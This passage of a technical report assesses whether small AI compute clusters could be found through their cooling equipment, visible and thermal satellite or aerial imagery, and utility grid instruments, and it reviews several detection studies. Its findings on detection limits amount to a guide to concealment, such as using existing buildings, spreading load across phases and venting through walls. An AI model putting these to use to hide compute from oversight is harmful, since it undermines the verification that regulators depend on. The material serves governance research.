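Moving air cannot carry enough heat out of the densest racks. UC Davis's account of a 2026 comparison of seven cooling strategies describes air as increasingly insufficient for racks above 100 kilowatts. Both of Nvidia's recent 72-chip racks exceed this level. In these racks, liquid flows through metal plates on the chips and absorbs the heat. A coolant distribution unit, which is an indoor cabinet with pumps and a heat exchanger, then transfers the heat to the building's water loop. One unit can typically handle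 more than a megawatt.

Air-cooled servers can also use chilled water. A rear-door heat exchanger is a radiator in the back of a rack that cools the exhaust air before it reaches the room. It normally removes 30 to 40 kilowatts, roughly enough for a rack of four H100 servers. Because these doors need chilled water, a site that uses them may have an outdoor chiller where a similar site without them would have split units.

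Liquid-cooled sites often don't need mechanical chillers, though NVIDIA lists them among the main ways to remove heat from such sites. Conventional systems chill water to about 7°C to cool the air in the room, but water that cools chips more directly can be much warmer. Whenever the outside air is cooler than the water, a dry cooler can remove the heat without a compressor. A dry cooler circulates the water through a coil with fans, and none of the water evaporates. The largest models remove up to 2 megawatts with more than 20 fans. A Vera Rubin rack, at 227 kilowatts, would need two or three fans of that size.

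Without compressors, the site uses less electricity and gives off less heat, but the servers' own heat still has to go outdoors through a box with fans on top. Parshall thinks the most efficient machines offer little advantage to someone hiding a cluster, partly because they need specialized equipment. Most of that equipment is out of sight, but the outdoor part may be slightly more conspicuous than an air-cooled cluster's, because even one liquid-cooled rack needs a water system, and most small buildings with that much cooling have only packaged units. CBECS has no separate category for dry coolers, so the survey does not show how rare they are on small buildings.

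## What visible-light satellite and aerial pictures can find

Most public work on finding AI data centers from pictures concerns very large sites. In late November 2026, Epoch AI's list covered 99 sites with a combined IT power of 15.7 gigawatts, an average of about 160 megawatts each. A one-megawatt cluster is less than a hundredth of that size. Epoch AI publishes its method in detail, so readers can check which steps would still work on a small cluster.

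### How analysts find a large data center

Epoch AI usually first learns of a site from company announcements, news reports, other databases or social media posts. These may name only a city or county, so analysts then search images of that area. After *The New York Times* reported on Amazon data centers in Mississippi, they searched Madison County, found a large patch of newly cleared land, and matched the buildings there to those at an Amazon site they already knew in Indiana. If they can't find a site in the images, they look for an address in written sources such as building permits. They also find some sites by accident. While looking for part of Meta's Prometheus site in an Ohio business park, they came across Amazon and Microsoft data centers nearby.

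Epoch AI uses three features together to tell a modern AI data center from a warehouse or factory. Cooling units, which are usually rectangular boxes with fans on top, sit on the roof or around the building. Backup generators form a row of plainer boxes along the building's side. A substation, which in the United States usually looks like a gray slab covered with electrical equipment, connects the site to the grid.

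Other researchers also start from known locations. *Assessing the Carbon Emissions and Energy Consumption of U.S. Hyperscale Data Centers* (2026) took the addresses of sites run by the largest operators, matched them to building outlines from the public map OpenStreetMap, and used pictures to check that each building could reasonably be a data center. Checking a known address is much easier than finding the right building among the 64 million American outlines on that map.

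### From fans to megawatts

Once analysts have located a site, they estimate its power from its cooling equipment. Epoch AI used the specifications of hundreds of cooling products to work out how a unit's capacity depends on its type, floor area, and the number and diameter of its fans. The calculation is then:

IT power = capacity per cooling unit × number of units ÷ cooling overhead

The overhead allows for heat from sources other than the servers, such as power supplies and lighting.

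At a Google building in Omaha, Nebraska, analysts counted seven cooling towers, each with two fans 5.5 meters across. They used a model to estimate a cooling capacity of 210.5 megawatts from these figures. A permit listed the towers' water flow as 144,480 gallons per minute, which converts to about 212 megawatts of cooling.

Most estimates are less exact. Epoch AI expects 80% of its IT power figures to fall within a factor of 1.4 of the true value, so a site it puts at 100 megawatts probably has between about 70 and 140. Errors are larger when analysts mistake one type of equipment for another. The model first put Microsoft's Fairwater site in Wisconsin at 1.5 gigawatts because analysts had taken air-cooled condensers for cooling towers.

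Estimating the number of chips adds uncertainty. *What Huawei's Horinger data center reveals about China's compute gap* (Cottier and Bye, 2026) examines a campus of nearly identical three-story buildings in Inner Mongolia. Cottier and Bye excluded one zone because it had far fewer cooling towers than the others, and estimated that the four buildings with dense cooling had an IT power of 286 megawatts. For the three of those buildings already running, they estimated 81,000 H100-equivalents, with a 90% confidence interval from 36,000 to 141,000.

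Pictures can also show whether cooling equipment is running. At Horinger, Cottier and Bye saw what looked like water vapor above a cooling tower, and colored "ghosts" around fans that indicated movement. At an Alibaba site, Epoch AI's analysts noticed snow in the fan openings of some chillers but not others, which suggested that only the clear ones were running. Checking for snow could also work on a single rooftop unit, where a clear fan on a snowy roof would be evidence of winter cooling. Offices rarely need cooling in winter, but cold stores do.

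### Coverage and the smallest sites

As of December 3, 2026, Epoch AI estimated that its data covered 46% of the world's deployed AI computing capacity, with a 90% confidence interval from 30% to 79%. The figure was 15% in November 2025, according to 404 Media's *Researchers Are Hunting America for Hidden Datacenters*. The remaining capacity is not necessarily hard to see, because Epoch AI only includes sites above a certain size. Its *Largest AI data centers ranked by power capacity, 2026* gives the threshold as roughly 100 megawatts of IT power at full buildout, or less outside the United States, and most listed sites opened in 2024 or later. But Epoch AI also describes sites below 100 megawatts as harder to find.

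A few smaller sites are on the list anyway. The following five are among the smallest in a copy of the data that the website Globaia built in September 2026:

| Site | IT power | H100-equivalents | What pictures showed | Written evidence |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| xAI QTS Atlanta, Georgia | 17 MW | 11,500 | Nothing that analysts could attribute to the cluster | Bond documents, press |
| CoreWeave Dalton, Georgia | 28 MW | 32,200 | A new building, later with rows of cooling units | Company filings |
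| Southgate Melbourne, Australia | 41 MW | 46,500 | 53 chillers with 20 fans each | Company announcement |
| CoreWeave Norway | 42 MW | 50,800 | A new building that appeared operational | Company announcements |
| Microsoft SAT14, Texas | 47 MW | 45,200 | Land clearing, then chillers installed in stages | State construction records |

Written records supplied part of the evidence for all five. The smallest, the Atlanta cluster, has 12,448 accelerators and occupies part of a building shared with other tenants. Epoch AI's *xAI QTS Atlanta* lists its cooling as unknown for that reason, and takes the chip count from documents reported by Business Insider. Pictures could show that the building was a data center, but not identify one tenant's AI cluster inside it. Hosted clusters that draw well over one megawatt can therefore go unidentified in pictures.

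### What pictures settled at Ajman and Memphis

The Federation of American Scientists' *Tracking Hyperscale AI Data Center Growth with Satellite Imagery* compares pictures of two large sites with public statements about them. The first is a 100-megawatt data center that Khazna is building in Ajman, in the United Arab Emirates. In October 2024, Khazna announced that it had broken ground. A free image taken a day earlier by the European Sentinel-2 satellite confirmed this, even though each pixel was ten meters wide. In April 2025, the company reported that the steel structures were complete. A sharper picture taken 18 days earlier showed unfinished foundations, and the steel frame was only nearing completion in August.

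These pictures answered a question about construction progress, though the study acknowledges that Khazna may have meant something else by "steel structures". They showed less about the building's purpose. An image from May 2024, five months before the announcement, showed two fenced construction yards and some temporary storage units, which could have belonged to almost any large project.

The second site is Colossus in Memphis, Tennessee, where xAI runs about 200,000 accelerators. Pictures showed three substations. The local utility had published the capacities of two, at 8 and 150 megawatts. The third was about as large as the 150-megawatt one, so the study inferred that it had the same capacity, and the utility's statements supported this. Photographs from a chartered plane showed 35 gas turbines in April 2025, when xAI had permission for 15. A satellite image from October showed 12.

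The company's power use was harder to determine. Estimates from the cooling equipment ranged from about 200 to 500 megawatts, while the published capacity was 300 megawatts. According to the study, pictures cannot show the chips or how fast the fans turn, and the main hall might not be recognizable without the equipment around it.

In both cases the analyst knew where to look. The Federation of American Scientists considers pictures poorly suited to finding data centers whose location is unknown, and warns that even very large ones may look too generic to identify. Smaller ones may occupy existing commercial or industrial buildings and have none of the distinctive features.

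### Clymer's classifier and the 10-megawatt figure

In 2025 the AI safety researcher Joshua Clymer released *Data Center Classifier*, a program for recognizing data centers in images. Koopmanschap and Barten rely on its results for their estimate that satellites reliably detect facilities above 10 megawatts. They report that it recognized every site above that size in its sample and missed all four smaller ones. The four had capacities of 0.5, 0.5, 1.2 and 3.2 megawatts, and Clymer's notes describe the smallest as a small university cluster.

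Four misses are weak evidence about small sites. A classifier that found 30% of them would miss four in a row about a quarter of the time, and one that found half would miss all four 6% of the time. The sample also contained no sites between 3.2 and 10 megawatts, so the results are compatible with a detection limit anywhere in that range. The 10-megawatt figure is a round number above the gap, and no test established it as the limit.

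The perfect score on large sites is also hard to interpret, because Koopmanschap and Barten do not state how many large sites there were. If there were only ten, a classifier with a true success rate of 74% would have found them all one time in 20. With 100 sites, a classifier would need a true success rate of 97% to find them all that often.

They do not report the number of false alarms or describe the classifier's design either. A program that labeled every building a data center would also find every large site. At a false alarm rate of 0.1%, a classifier run on the 64 million American building outlines on OpenStreetMap would flag 64,000 ordinary buildings.

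Koopmanschap and Barten also support the figure by arguing that cooling towers look out of place beside a small building. However, some much larger data centers have no towers, and some have no visible cooling. Epoch AI notes that Amazon's standard building can hold tens of thousands of the company's Trainium accelerators without obvious fans outside.

Even if the limit in megawatts were correct, the computing capacity that fits below it would keep changing. By Epoch AI's figures, the Atlanta cluster, which uses older H100 and A100 chips, provides about 660 H100-equivalents per megawatt of IT power, while the Dalton site, which uses Nvidia's newer B300, provides about 1,150. A site just under 10 megawatts could therefore hold about 6,600 H100-equivalents with the older mix or 11,500 with the newer chips.

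### Why sharper pictures do not solve the problem

Pixel size determines which objects an analyst can see. The Federation of American Scientists recommends pixels of 50 centimeters or smaller for recognizing the main equipment of a large data center, and smaller than 30 centimeters for seeing the fans on air-cooled chillers. A condenser one meter wide spans about three 30-centimeter pixels, which is enough to show that a box is there, and a chiller several meters long is clearer. Current satellites can therefore detect much of the outdoor equipment that a small cluster needs.

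Commercial images cost from about $15 to several hundred dollars per square kilometer, so covering a city of 1,000 square kilometers once would cost from about $15,000 to several hundred thousand dollars. A government could afford this, but it would then have to work out which of the thousands of rooftop units in the images cooled computers.

An oil refinery is recognizable in much coarser images. *OGNet* (2020) describes a program trained to find refineries in aerial pictures with 2.5-meter pixels, each wider than a rooftop condenser. The paper chose refineries because they have large footprints and consistent features, which a small cluster lacks. Of the three features that Epoch AI looks for, a small cluster may have only the cooling units, and other buildings use the same models. It does not need its own substation, and any backup generator could equally belong to a clinic or a supermarket.

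Epoch AI's fan-counting method could still help an analyst check whether a small building has an unusual amount of cooling for its floor area. Comparing the cooling on similar buildings at Horinger was informative because Cottier and Bye already knew the campus was a data center. An analyst looking at an unknown building would first have to rule out other uses that need a lot of cooling.

Aircraft and drones can take much sharper pictures than satellites. The study of hyperscale data centers used an image collection with pixels as small as 3 centimeters. At that resolution, a one-meter condenser spans more than 30 pixels. Koopmanschap and Barten note that aircraft can also photograph buildings at an angle, which could reveal wall-mounted condensers or air openings that a view from above would miss. Epoch AI sometimes uses drone footage to identify types of cooling equipment. But a sharper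 picture of an ordinary air conditioner does not show what it cools, so Koopmanschap and Barten expect aerial surveillance to have the same difficulty with small clusters as satellites do. Aerial surveillance also requires access to the airspace, which a government can refuse.

### New campuses and converted rooms

Pictures of large sites are most useful during construction. The land changes color as builders strip it, and foundations, steel frames and cooling units then appear over months or years. Pictures taken before the roof goes on can reveal the planned layout of the racks. In *Quantifying Vegetation Loss Around the Largest U.S. Data Centers*, Janosov used free Sentinel-2 images, whose pixels are ten meters wide, to study how much vegetation builders had cleared.

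A hundred H100s in ordinary servers need about 20 square meters for their racks, a fifth of the area covered by a 100-square-meter pixel. Sharper pictures cannot show the installation either if the owner uses an existing building, because the work takes place under a roof. Vans may deliver equipment for a few days, but a satellite would have to pass at the right time to photograph them, and the same vans could be delivering office furniture.

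The new cooling units are the most lasting outdoor trace of such a conversion. An inspector could compare recent and archived pictures to find roofs that have gained one. However, about 2.6 million American commercial buildings have packaged units, and if each building replaces its equipment every 15 to 20 years, about 130,000 to 170,000 do so each year. Counting only net additions would exclude many of these replacements but still include shops that become restaurants and offices that expand. A cluster that uses a building's spare cooling capacity might not add a unit.

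Commercial records of data centers also become less complete as sites get smaller. In November 2026, the market tracker Cleanview counted 1,419 operating data center buildings in the United States, focusing on large and AI sites. The 2018 federal survey estimated that 116,000 commercial buildings contained a data center of some kind, about 80 times as many. The definitions differ, but the gap suggests that most small computer rooms are missing from the kind of list analysts use to decide where to look.

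## What thermal cameras in orbit and in the air can measure

Ordinary pictures can show where a building's cooling equipment is, but rarely whether it is running. Thermal cameras can help because running equipment is warmer than its surroundings. For a small cluster, the results depend mostly on the camera's pixel size and when it takes the picture.

### What the camera records

Every surface gives off infrared light, and the amount rises with the fourth power of its temperature:

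power per square meter = emissivity × 5.67 × 10^-8 × temperature^4

The power is in watts and the temperature in kelvins (K), which count up from absolute zero in steps the size of a degree Celsius. Emissivity measures how well a material radiates, on a scale from 0 to 1. A surface with an emissivity of 1 gives off 459 watts per square meter at 300 K (27°C) and 558 watts per square meter, or 22% more, at 315 K.

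Cameras in orbit use two bands of infrared light that pass through clear air. The mid-wave band covers wavelengths of roughly 3 to 5 micrometers, and the long-wave band roughly 8 to 14. Warm objects stand out more in the mid-wave band. Heating a surface from 300 K to 315 K makes it about 77% brighter at 4 micrometers but 26% brighter at 10.

Air absorbs little light in the bands that thermal cameras use, and a gas emits little light at wavelengths where it absorbs little. The warm air leaving a condenser is therefore almost invisible to the camera, which records the condenser's coil and casing and the roof around them.

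A thermal image is a poor measure of a cluster's heat output because nearly all the heat leaves with the air. Arizona State University's *Turning down the heat from data centers* (2026) reports that air left the condensers of large data centers 8°C to 14°C warmer than the surrounding air. A condenser must be hotter than the air it heats, so 15°C above the surroundings is a reasonable figure for its surface. Ten square meters of condenser at that temperature radiate about one kilowatt more than when switched off. A cluster of 100 H100s gives off about 160 kilowatts, so with a condenser that size, more than 99% of the heat leaves with the air. A larger condenser with faster fans could remove the same heat at a lower surface temperature and would look cooler in the image.

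Materials also affect the reading. Bare metal has a low emissivity and partly reflects the cold sky. By the formula above, a metal roof at 27°C with an emissivity of 0.3, under a sky that radiates like a surface at −23°C, would appear to be at about −5°C. eoPortal's *HotSat / SatVu*, a catalogue entry on a British company's thermal satellites, shows this effect in images from a test flight over Birkenhead in England. Buildings that probably have metal roofs appear dark, while small lakes, which cool slowly at night, appear bright. A condenser's painted casing radiates well, but its bare aluminum fins may look cooler than they are.

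### How large pixels dilute a small source

A pixel that covers both a warm condenser and cooler ground gives roughly the average of the two:

pixel temperature rise = (hot area ÷ pixel area) × surface temperature rise

Landsat 8 and 9, two American government satellites, have thermal pixels 100 meters wide, each covering 10,000 square meters. A 10-square-meter condenser 15 K warmer than its surroundings raises one pixel's reading by 10 ÷ 10,000 × 15, or 0.015 K. This is less than the sensor's noise, the random variation between readings of the same surface, which is about 0.05 K. A pixel 3.5 meters wide covers only 12.25 square meters, so the same condenser raises its reading by about 12 K.

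The table extends the calculation to other clusters, assuming ten square meters of condenser for every 100 H100s. ECOSTRESS is a NASA instrument on the International Space Station. HotSat, the satellite series in eoPortal's entry, belongs to the company SatVu.

| Instrument | Pixel size | Noise | 16 H100s | 100 H100s | 600 H100s |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Landsat 8 and 9 | 100 m | about 0.05 K | 0.002 K | 0.015 K | 0.09 K |
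| ECOSTRESS | 38 × 69 m | about 0.15 K | 0.01 K | 0.06 K | 0.3 K |
| HotSat | 3.5 m | no figure in eoPortal's entry | 2 K | 12 K | 15 K, over several pixels |

The HotSat figures are for the best case, in which the warm equipment falls entirely inside one pixel. If the condenser for 100 chips sat where four pixels meet, each pixel would appear about 3 K warmer. For 16 chips, the rise would be 0.5 K.

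By this calculation, the equipment for 600 chips produces a signal above the noise of both government instruments. That is not enough to make it detectable in practice, because neighboring roofs, lawns and parking lots differ by several degrees, and each changes from day to day with sun, wind and moisture. If an analyst could pick out a rise of 1 K against this background, a Landsat pixel would have to contain about 670 square meters of condenser, which at the same ratio corresponds to 6,700 H100s and about 11 megawatts. An ECOSTRESS pixel would have to contain about 175 square meters, which corresponds to about 1,750 H100s and 2.8 megawatts. These limits are rough, but they imply that neither instrument can detect a cluster below one megawatt.

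Thermal pixels are large partly because thermal infrared has a longer wavelength than visible light. A telescope's blur is proportional to the wavelength divided by the width of its mirror or lens. From 500 kilometers up, a telescope half a meter wide can separate objects about 0.6 meters apart in visible light, 5 meters apart at 4 micrometers and 12 meters apart at 10 micrometers. At 10 micrometers, it would have to be 20 times as wide to match its resolution in visible light. The finer resolution at 4 micrometers makes the mid-wave band, which SatVu uses, attractive for small satellites.

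### Sunlight, night and winter

At noon on a clear summer day, the sun delivers about 1,000 watts to each square meter of a flat roof. A 2,000-square-meter roof receives about 2 megawatts, more than 12 times the heat from 100 H100s. A cluster of 16 H100s produces 26 kilowatts, about 1% of the sunlight on that roof. If a black roof absorbs 90% of the sunlight and a white one 30%, the black roof absorbs 1.2 megawatts more, which also exceeds the heat from either cluster.

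Very little of the cluster's heat passes through the roof, because the cooling system carries it outside. A well-insulated roof might let through 0.25 watts per square meter for each degree of difference between indoors and outdoors. With the server room at 25°C and the air outside at 0°C, that is about 6 watts per square meter. An outdoor surface in a light breeze loses 10 to 15 watts per square meter for each degree it warms, so the roof would be about half a degree warmer than one over an unheated room. The roof of an office heated to 20°C would be only about 0.1°C cooler than the cluster's, so a search for hot roofs would mostly find poorly insulated buildings.

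A running condenser is easier to pick out in thermal images taken at night than at noon. Sunlight no longer heats the surfaces around it or reflects off them into mid-wave cameras. The condenser's surface stays above air temperature, while the roof can cool below air temperature on a clear night by radiating heat to the sky. Contrast is usually best shortly before dawn because concrete and asphalt stay warm for hours after sunset.

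A cluster's condenser is easiest to pick out in winter, when most offices and shops have theirs switched off. But if the cluster uses an air economizer in cold weather, its condenser also goes cold and the heat leaves through a vent. If that vent is in a wall, a satellite looking straight down records almost none of the heat.

Repeated pictures are more informative than a single one. A condenser that runs half the time, at random, has about one chance in 1,000 of being warm in all ten pictures taken on different nights. One that runs three-quarters of the time has about a 6% chance. Ten warm readings would be good evidence of a nearly constant cooling load, but would not show what the unit cools.

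### The satellites available in late 2026

Landsat 8 and 9 each pass over a given place every 16 days, so together they provide an image every 8 days. They pass at about ten in the morning, when the sun has already begun to warm the roofs, though operators can also schedule night images. ECOSTRESS, which is mounted on the space station, returns every few days at varying hours, so it is better for comparing day with night. The station's orbit keeps it from covering places north of about 54°N, such as Moscow. Both sets of data are free, but their pixels are too large to pick out a single building's air conditioner.

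SatVu's satellites are the main commercial source of sharper thermal pictures, but their record is short. HotSat-1 launched in June 2023 and failed that December. The company then had no working satellite of its own until HotSat-2 launched in March 2026. HotSat-2 began commercial operations by the end of June, according to SatNews' *SatVu Initiates Commercial Operations for HotSat-2 Thermal Satellite* (2026). SatNews' *SatVu Releases HotSat-3 First Light Images as Thermal Demand Rises* (2026) reported HotSat-3's first pictures on December 7.

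Two satellites can't watch a place continuously. SpaceNews' *SatVu to expand thermal imaging constellation with NATO-backed funds* describes a plan for nine, which would photograph the same place 10 to 20 times a day. At the same rate per satellite, two would photograph it about two to four times a day, counting both day and night.

Each picture also covers only 16 square kilometers, according to SatVu's *Thermal eyes on global data-centre expansion* (2026). Covering a city of 1,000 square kilometers once would therefore take at least 63 pictures, and covering it on ten clear winter nights would take at least 630, in competition with orders from the company's other customers. Clouds block infrared light in both bands, although SatVu advertises oversight that works "regardless of weather". A cloudy city in winter might go weeks without a usable night picture.

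In September 2026, Hydrosat (2026), another thermal imaging company, announced a set of satellites called Osiris that would combine high resolution with daily coverage of wide areas. Daily coverage would help establish whether a cooling unit runs all the time, but only if the pixels were also small enough to isolate the unit. The condenser for 100 H100s would raise the temperature measured in a 10-meter pixel by 1.5 K, but in a 30-meter pixel by only 0.17 K.

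### What thermal pictures have shown at large sites

The best-known thermal picture of a computing site shows a bitcoin mine in Rockdale, Texas. SatVu released it in December 2025 without naming the owner. The *Space.com* article *Satellites reveal heat leaking from largest US cryptocurrency mining center* notes that Rockdale is home to the Riot Platforms mine, which uses 700 megawatts. The picture probably dates from 2023, since HotSat-1 was the only satellite SatVu had flown before releasing the picture.

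SatVu says the picture shows separate heat patterns for the rooftop chillers, transformers and electrical yards, and which parts of the site were running. This is plausible, because equipment that large fills many 3.5-meter pixels. SatVu has not published the site's meter readings with the picture, so outsiders can't check how accurately the heat patterns track the load.

SatVu sells thermal images to investors who want to know when a new data center starts up and whether all of it is running. An inspector could also use them to check a declared site that is supposed to be shut down. The inspector would already know what the site was and would only have to find out whether it was active.

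SatNow's *SatVu Releases First Light Imagery from HotSat-2 Satellite* reports that HotSat-2 recorded activity at a refinery in Cuba on April 25, 2026, two days before the government announced that production had restarted. Clark (2026), in *This UK Satellite's Thermal Camera Raises Major Privacy Concerns*, relays SatVu's claim that it can tell whether individual machines, such as a nuclear reactor's pumps, are running.

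The pictures are good evidence that satellites can detect activity at large industrial plants, but weak evidence that they could find an unknown one, because all these sites were known in advance. The pictures also do little to distinguish one kind of computing from another, since an AI data center with the same cooling equipment as the Rockdale mine could produce the same picture. The mine uses more than 4,000 times as much power as a cluster of 100 H100s.

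At that smaller size, a 3.5-meter pixel over the condenser would still be about 12 K warmer than its surroundings on a good night. SatVu's camera should detect this unless its noise is far worse than that of other thermal cameras. But the analyst would see only one or two warm pixels on a roof, and a working air conditioner of the same capacity would look the same. For 16 H100s, the pixel would be at most 2 K warmer, which is within the ordinary variation between roofing materials.

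### Cameras on aircraft and drones

Flying lower shrinks the pixels in proportion to the distance. Before the first launch, Surrey Satellite Technology, which built HotSat-1, tested the camera on a light aircraft at 2,400 meters. A satellite at 500 kilometers is about 200 times farther away, so a lens that gives 3.5-meter pixels from orbit would give pixels of about 2 centimeters from the aircraft. A much simpler camera could easily achieve half-meter pixels. Ten square meters of condenser would then cover 40 pixels, each showing nearly the full 15 K.

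With half-meter pixels, dilution is no longer a problem even for a 16-chip cluster, because its condenser covers about six pixels. Ordinary thermal cameras can measure differences of a tenth of a degree. An aircraft can also fly on the clearest night of the month and photograph walls at an angle. The angled view helps detect clusters cooled with outside air, because their warm exhaust barely shows in thermal images but heats the grille and the wall around it.

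Closer pictures may show which of several fans are turning, or that one unit on a roof is warm while the rest are cold. On an office building in January, either would be a good reason to ask the owner what is in the room below, but the heat could come from a kitchen refrigerator, a telephone switch or the office's own server closet rather than an AI cluster. eoPortal's pictures from the test flight show how much else is warm at night. In the image of the Stanlow oil refinery, the engineers brightened the cooler parts to make them visible, which turned the hottest equipment featureless white.

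Higher resolution does not help with heat inside the building either. Clark notes that HotSat-2 cannot see through walls, and neither can a thermal camera ten meters from the building, because walls and ordinary window glass are opaque in the long-wave band. A camera outside can record the warmth that reaches their outer surfaces, but not the racks behind them.

### The heat-island study and why it does not apply

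*The data heat island effect* (Marinoni, Lio’ and colleagues, 2026) seems to contradict these limits. It reported that the ground around data centers warms by about 2°C when they start operating, and that satellites can measure the effect up to 10 kilometers from the data centers. If waste heat could cause this much warming, even coarse thermal images might reveal fairly small sites.

The study used surface temperatures from MODIS, a NASA sensor with pixels of about one kilometer, in a version processed to a 500-meter grid. The researchers started with more than 11,000 data centers and kept 8,472 outside dense urban areas, where other buildings would interfere less. They removed seasonal changes and outliers. For each site they then subtracted the average temperature of the preceding months from the temperature in the month when it opened:

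temperature increase = temperature in the opening month − average over the previous *k* months

The main results use five years of earlier data, so *k* is 60. The average increase was 2.07°C, and increases at individual sites ranged from 0.3°C to 9.1°C. The increase was still 1°C at 4.5 kilometers away and fell to 30% of its full strength at about 7 kilometers. The researchers counted up to 343 million people living within 10 kilometers of the sites.

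The blogger Andy Masley argues that the satellites recorded new roofs and pavement, which on a sunny day can be 20 K hotter than the grass they replace. A 500-meter pixel covers 250,000 square meters, so covering a tenth of it, or 25,000 square meters, with new roof and pavement would raise its measured temperature by 2 K with no servers running. The 9 K rise at the most extreme site would take 112,500 square meters, which is plausible for a large campus. The researchers did not compare their sites with new warehouses or shopping centers, so they could not separate the effect of the computers from that of the construction.

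Masley also checks whether waste heat could produce the effect. If all the heat from a 100-megawatt data center went into the ground within 1.6 kilometers, it would supply 12.5 watts per square meter, but keeping the ground 1.5 K warmer takes at least 15 watts per square meter. Since most of the heat rises or blows away, he estimates that waste heat accounts for 1% to 3% of the effect at that distance.

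Most sites in the study were much smaller than that. Judge (2026), in *Data centers face new scrutiny over heat island effect*, puts them at around 10 to 20 megawatts and agrees that roofs and parking lots are enough to explain the warming. Judge works for the Uptime Institute, which advises the data center industry and has an interest in the answer, but a simple calculation supports his explanation. A circle with a radius of 4.5 kilometers covers about 64 million square meters. Warming all of it by 1 K would take at least 640 megawatts, more than 30 times what a 20-megawatt site gives off.

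New buildings do not fully explain the data, because the temperature jumps in the month of opening, while construction takes much longer. Masley first suggested that builders add roofs and parking lots at the end, but he withdrew the part about roofs after readers objected, and he calls the jump a mystery. Waste heat does not explain it well either, because operators usually fill a data center with servers over months or years. The smallest increase at any site was 0.3°C, which is also odd. Weather alone can make a month a degree warmer or cooler than average, so some of the thousands of sites should have cooled. This suggests that the researchers' data processing may have contributed to the result.

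Measurements on the ground point to a much shorter range. Between June and October 2025, researchers at Arizona State University drove cars with temperature sensors around four data centers of 36 to 169 megawatts near Phoenix. Air downwind was on average 0.7°C to 0.9°C warmer than air upwind, and at most about 2°C warmer. They could detect the difference up to about 500 meters from the site. That is about a twentieth of the distance in the satellite study, even though air temperature responds to waste heat more directly than ground temperature does.

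Neither result could be used to find a small cluster. If the warming in Phoenix scales with heat output, 160 kilowatts would warm the air by at most 0.004°C at the same distances. Spread over a 500-meter pixel, the same heat comes to 0.64 watts per square meter, and if 2% to 5% of it reached the ground, the surface would warm by about 0.001 to 0.003 K. The satellites most likely recorded the effect of new roofs and pavement on open land, and there would be no such effect if the owner put the racks in an existing building.

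## The grid connection and what utility instruments register

A cluster's electricity use is easier to measure than its waste heat, because the power arrives through wires a utility already monitors. Utilities place instruments at several points between the power plant and the customer, mainly for billing and for protecting equipment. A small cluster is harder to see in the readings when more of the load passing through that point belongs to other customers or equipment.

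### From the transmission line to the meter

Power leaves a large plant on transmission lines at 115 to 765 kilovolts. Transmission substations lower the voltage, and distribution substations lower it again, to between 4 and 35 kilovolts. Medium-voltage lines called feeders carry the power through a neighborhood to service transformers, the cans on poles and metal boxes on the ground that lower the voltage to the level customers use. A short cable runs from the transformer to the customer's meter. The United States has roughly 60,000 distribution substations and 200,000 feeders.

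Parshall estimated the share of the load at each level that 16 H100s would account for, assuming they draw 26 kilowatts including cooling. The table extends the estimate to larger clusters. For most equipment, a capacity in kilovolt-amperes (kVA) or megavolt-amperes (MVA) is numerically close to the capacity in kilowatts or megawatts.

| Level | Typical load or capacity | 16 H100s (26 kW) | 100 H100s (160 kW) | 600 H100s (960 kW) |
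|---|---|---|---|---|
| Transmission line, 345 kV and up | hundreds of MW or more | under 0.01% | under 0.06% | under 0.4% |
| Transmission line, 115 kV | tens of MW | about 0.1% | about 0.6% | about 4% |
| Distribution substation | 10–100 MW | 0.03–0.3% | 0.2–1.6% | 1–10% |
| Feeder | 6.5 MVA at peak | 0.4% | 2.5% | 15% |
| Service transformer for homes | 25–50 kVA | half to all | over capacity | over capacity |

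The feeder figure is the median across 559 feeders belonging to Portland General Electric, a utility in Oregon. Feeders elsewhere may be larger or smaller.

A feeder has three wires, or phases, which each carry about a third of the load. If a 26-kilowatt cluster draws all its power from one phase, it accounts for about 1% of that phase's load at peak and 3% to 5% when demand is lowest. But commercial buildings often have a three-phase supply, and a cluster that spreads its load evenly adds only about 9 kilowatts to each phase, or 0.4% at peak. The wiring therefore strongly affects whether instruments upstream can detect the cluster.

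A 16-chip cluster would use the largest share of capacity at a transformer that serves homes, taking at least half of what the utility installed for several households. An overloaded transformer runs hot and can fail, which would give the utility a practical reason to investigate.

### What connection each size needs

Sixteen H100s draw about 108 amperes at 240 volts. American wiring rules generally require 25% spare capacity for loads that run continuously, so the cluster needs 135 amperes of capacity. Many American houses have a 200-ampere connection, which could physically supply the cluster, but two-thirds of its capacity would be taken up. A connection of this size is ordinary for a restaurant or a small shop.

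A hundred H100s need a three-phase supply. At 480 volts they draw about 190 amperes, so the supply is sized for about 240 to leave spare capacity. One ground-mounted transformer of about 225 kVA is enough, and a supermarket or mid-sized office building might have one of the same size.

Six hundred H100s draw about 1,150 amperes at 480 volts and need a transformer of 1,000 to 1,500 kVA. This is still a single metal box on a concrete pad, since ground-mounted transformers go up to about 3 MVA. Hospitals, large hotels and small factories have connections of this size. A new load this large would be 15% of a typical feeder's peak, so the utility would probably check whether the feeder had room for it. But if an earlier tenant used as much power, the connection already exists and the utility may have nothing to approve.

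Unlike a small cluster, a large AI campus connects to the transmission network through its own substation, because a 100-megawatt site would need the full capacity of about 15 typical feeders. Its application to connect creates records at the utility and the grid operator.

### What a customer meter records

An electronic meter samples voltage and current thousands of times a second, multiplies them, and adds the result to a running total of energy. An interval meter stores the energy used in each period, usually 15 minutes for business customers. The peak demand on a bill is the highest average load in any of these periods, so a one-second spike barely affects it.

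Most American businesses now have smart meters that can collect interval data. In 2025, these made up 85% of the country's 20.7 million commercial meters and 81% of its 1.04 million industrial meters, up from 62% and 58% in 2020.

Large customers' billing meters are typically accurate to 0.5% or better. For a separately metered cluster of 100 H100s, the error would be less than one kilowatt, and a month of readings would give the utility the average load and the load factor. Sixteen H100s in a building that otherwise averages 500 kilowatts would raise its average metered load by about 5%.

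Interval data cannot show changes in power within an interval. Some newer meters can calculate power every second, but by one industry estimate they made up only about 4% of American smart meters in 2021. The radio networks that collect the readings restrict the data further. On one manufacturer's network, each meter can typically send a small packet only once every few seconds, and it shares the network with its neighbors. Parshall found no American utility that continuously collected sub-second data from commercial meters outside pilot projects.

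### How finely a feeder instrument can measure

Utilities generally have a protection relay at the start of a feeder, which measures current and opens a circuit breaker when it detects a fault. Because the relay must be able to measure fault currents, which are many times larger than normal ones, it measures everyday load less accurately than a billing meter does.

Parshall used manufacturers' data sheets to estimate the error. One common relay may be off by 0.2% of its sensor's rated current. With a 400-ampere sensor, that is 0.8 amperes, or about 6 kilowatts on one phase at 7.6 kilovolts. With a 1,200-ampere sensor, it is about 18 kilowatts. Both errors are smaller than the 26 kilowatts that a 16-chip cluster wired to that phase would draw.

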